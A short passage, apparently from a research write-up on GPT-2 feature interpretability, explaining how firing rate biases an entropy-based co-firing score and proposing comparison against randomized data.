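The choice of score may partly explain the weak results. Without any association, every feature would have the same entropy apart from sampling error, which is large for rare features. The sampled GPT-2 features fire in about 18 of the 2,048 contexts on average, which leaves few chances to observe any partner and tends to lower the entropy. Comparing each feature's entropy with its value in randomized data would separate association from firing rate, and might make co-firing a better predictor.
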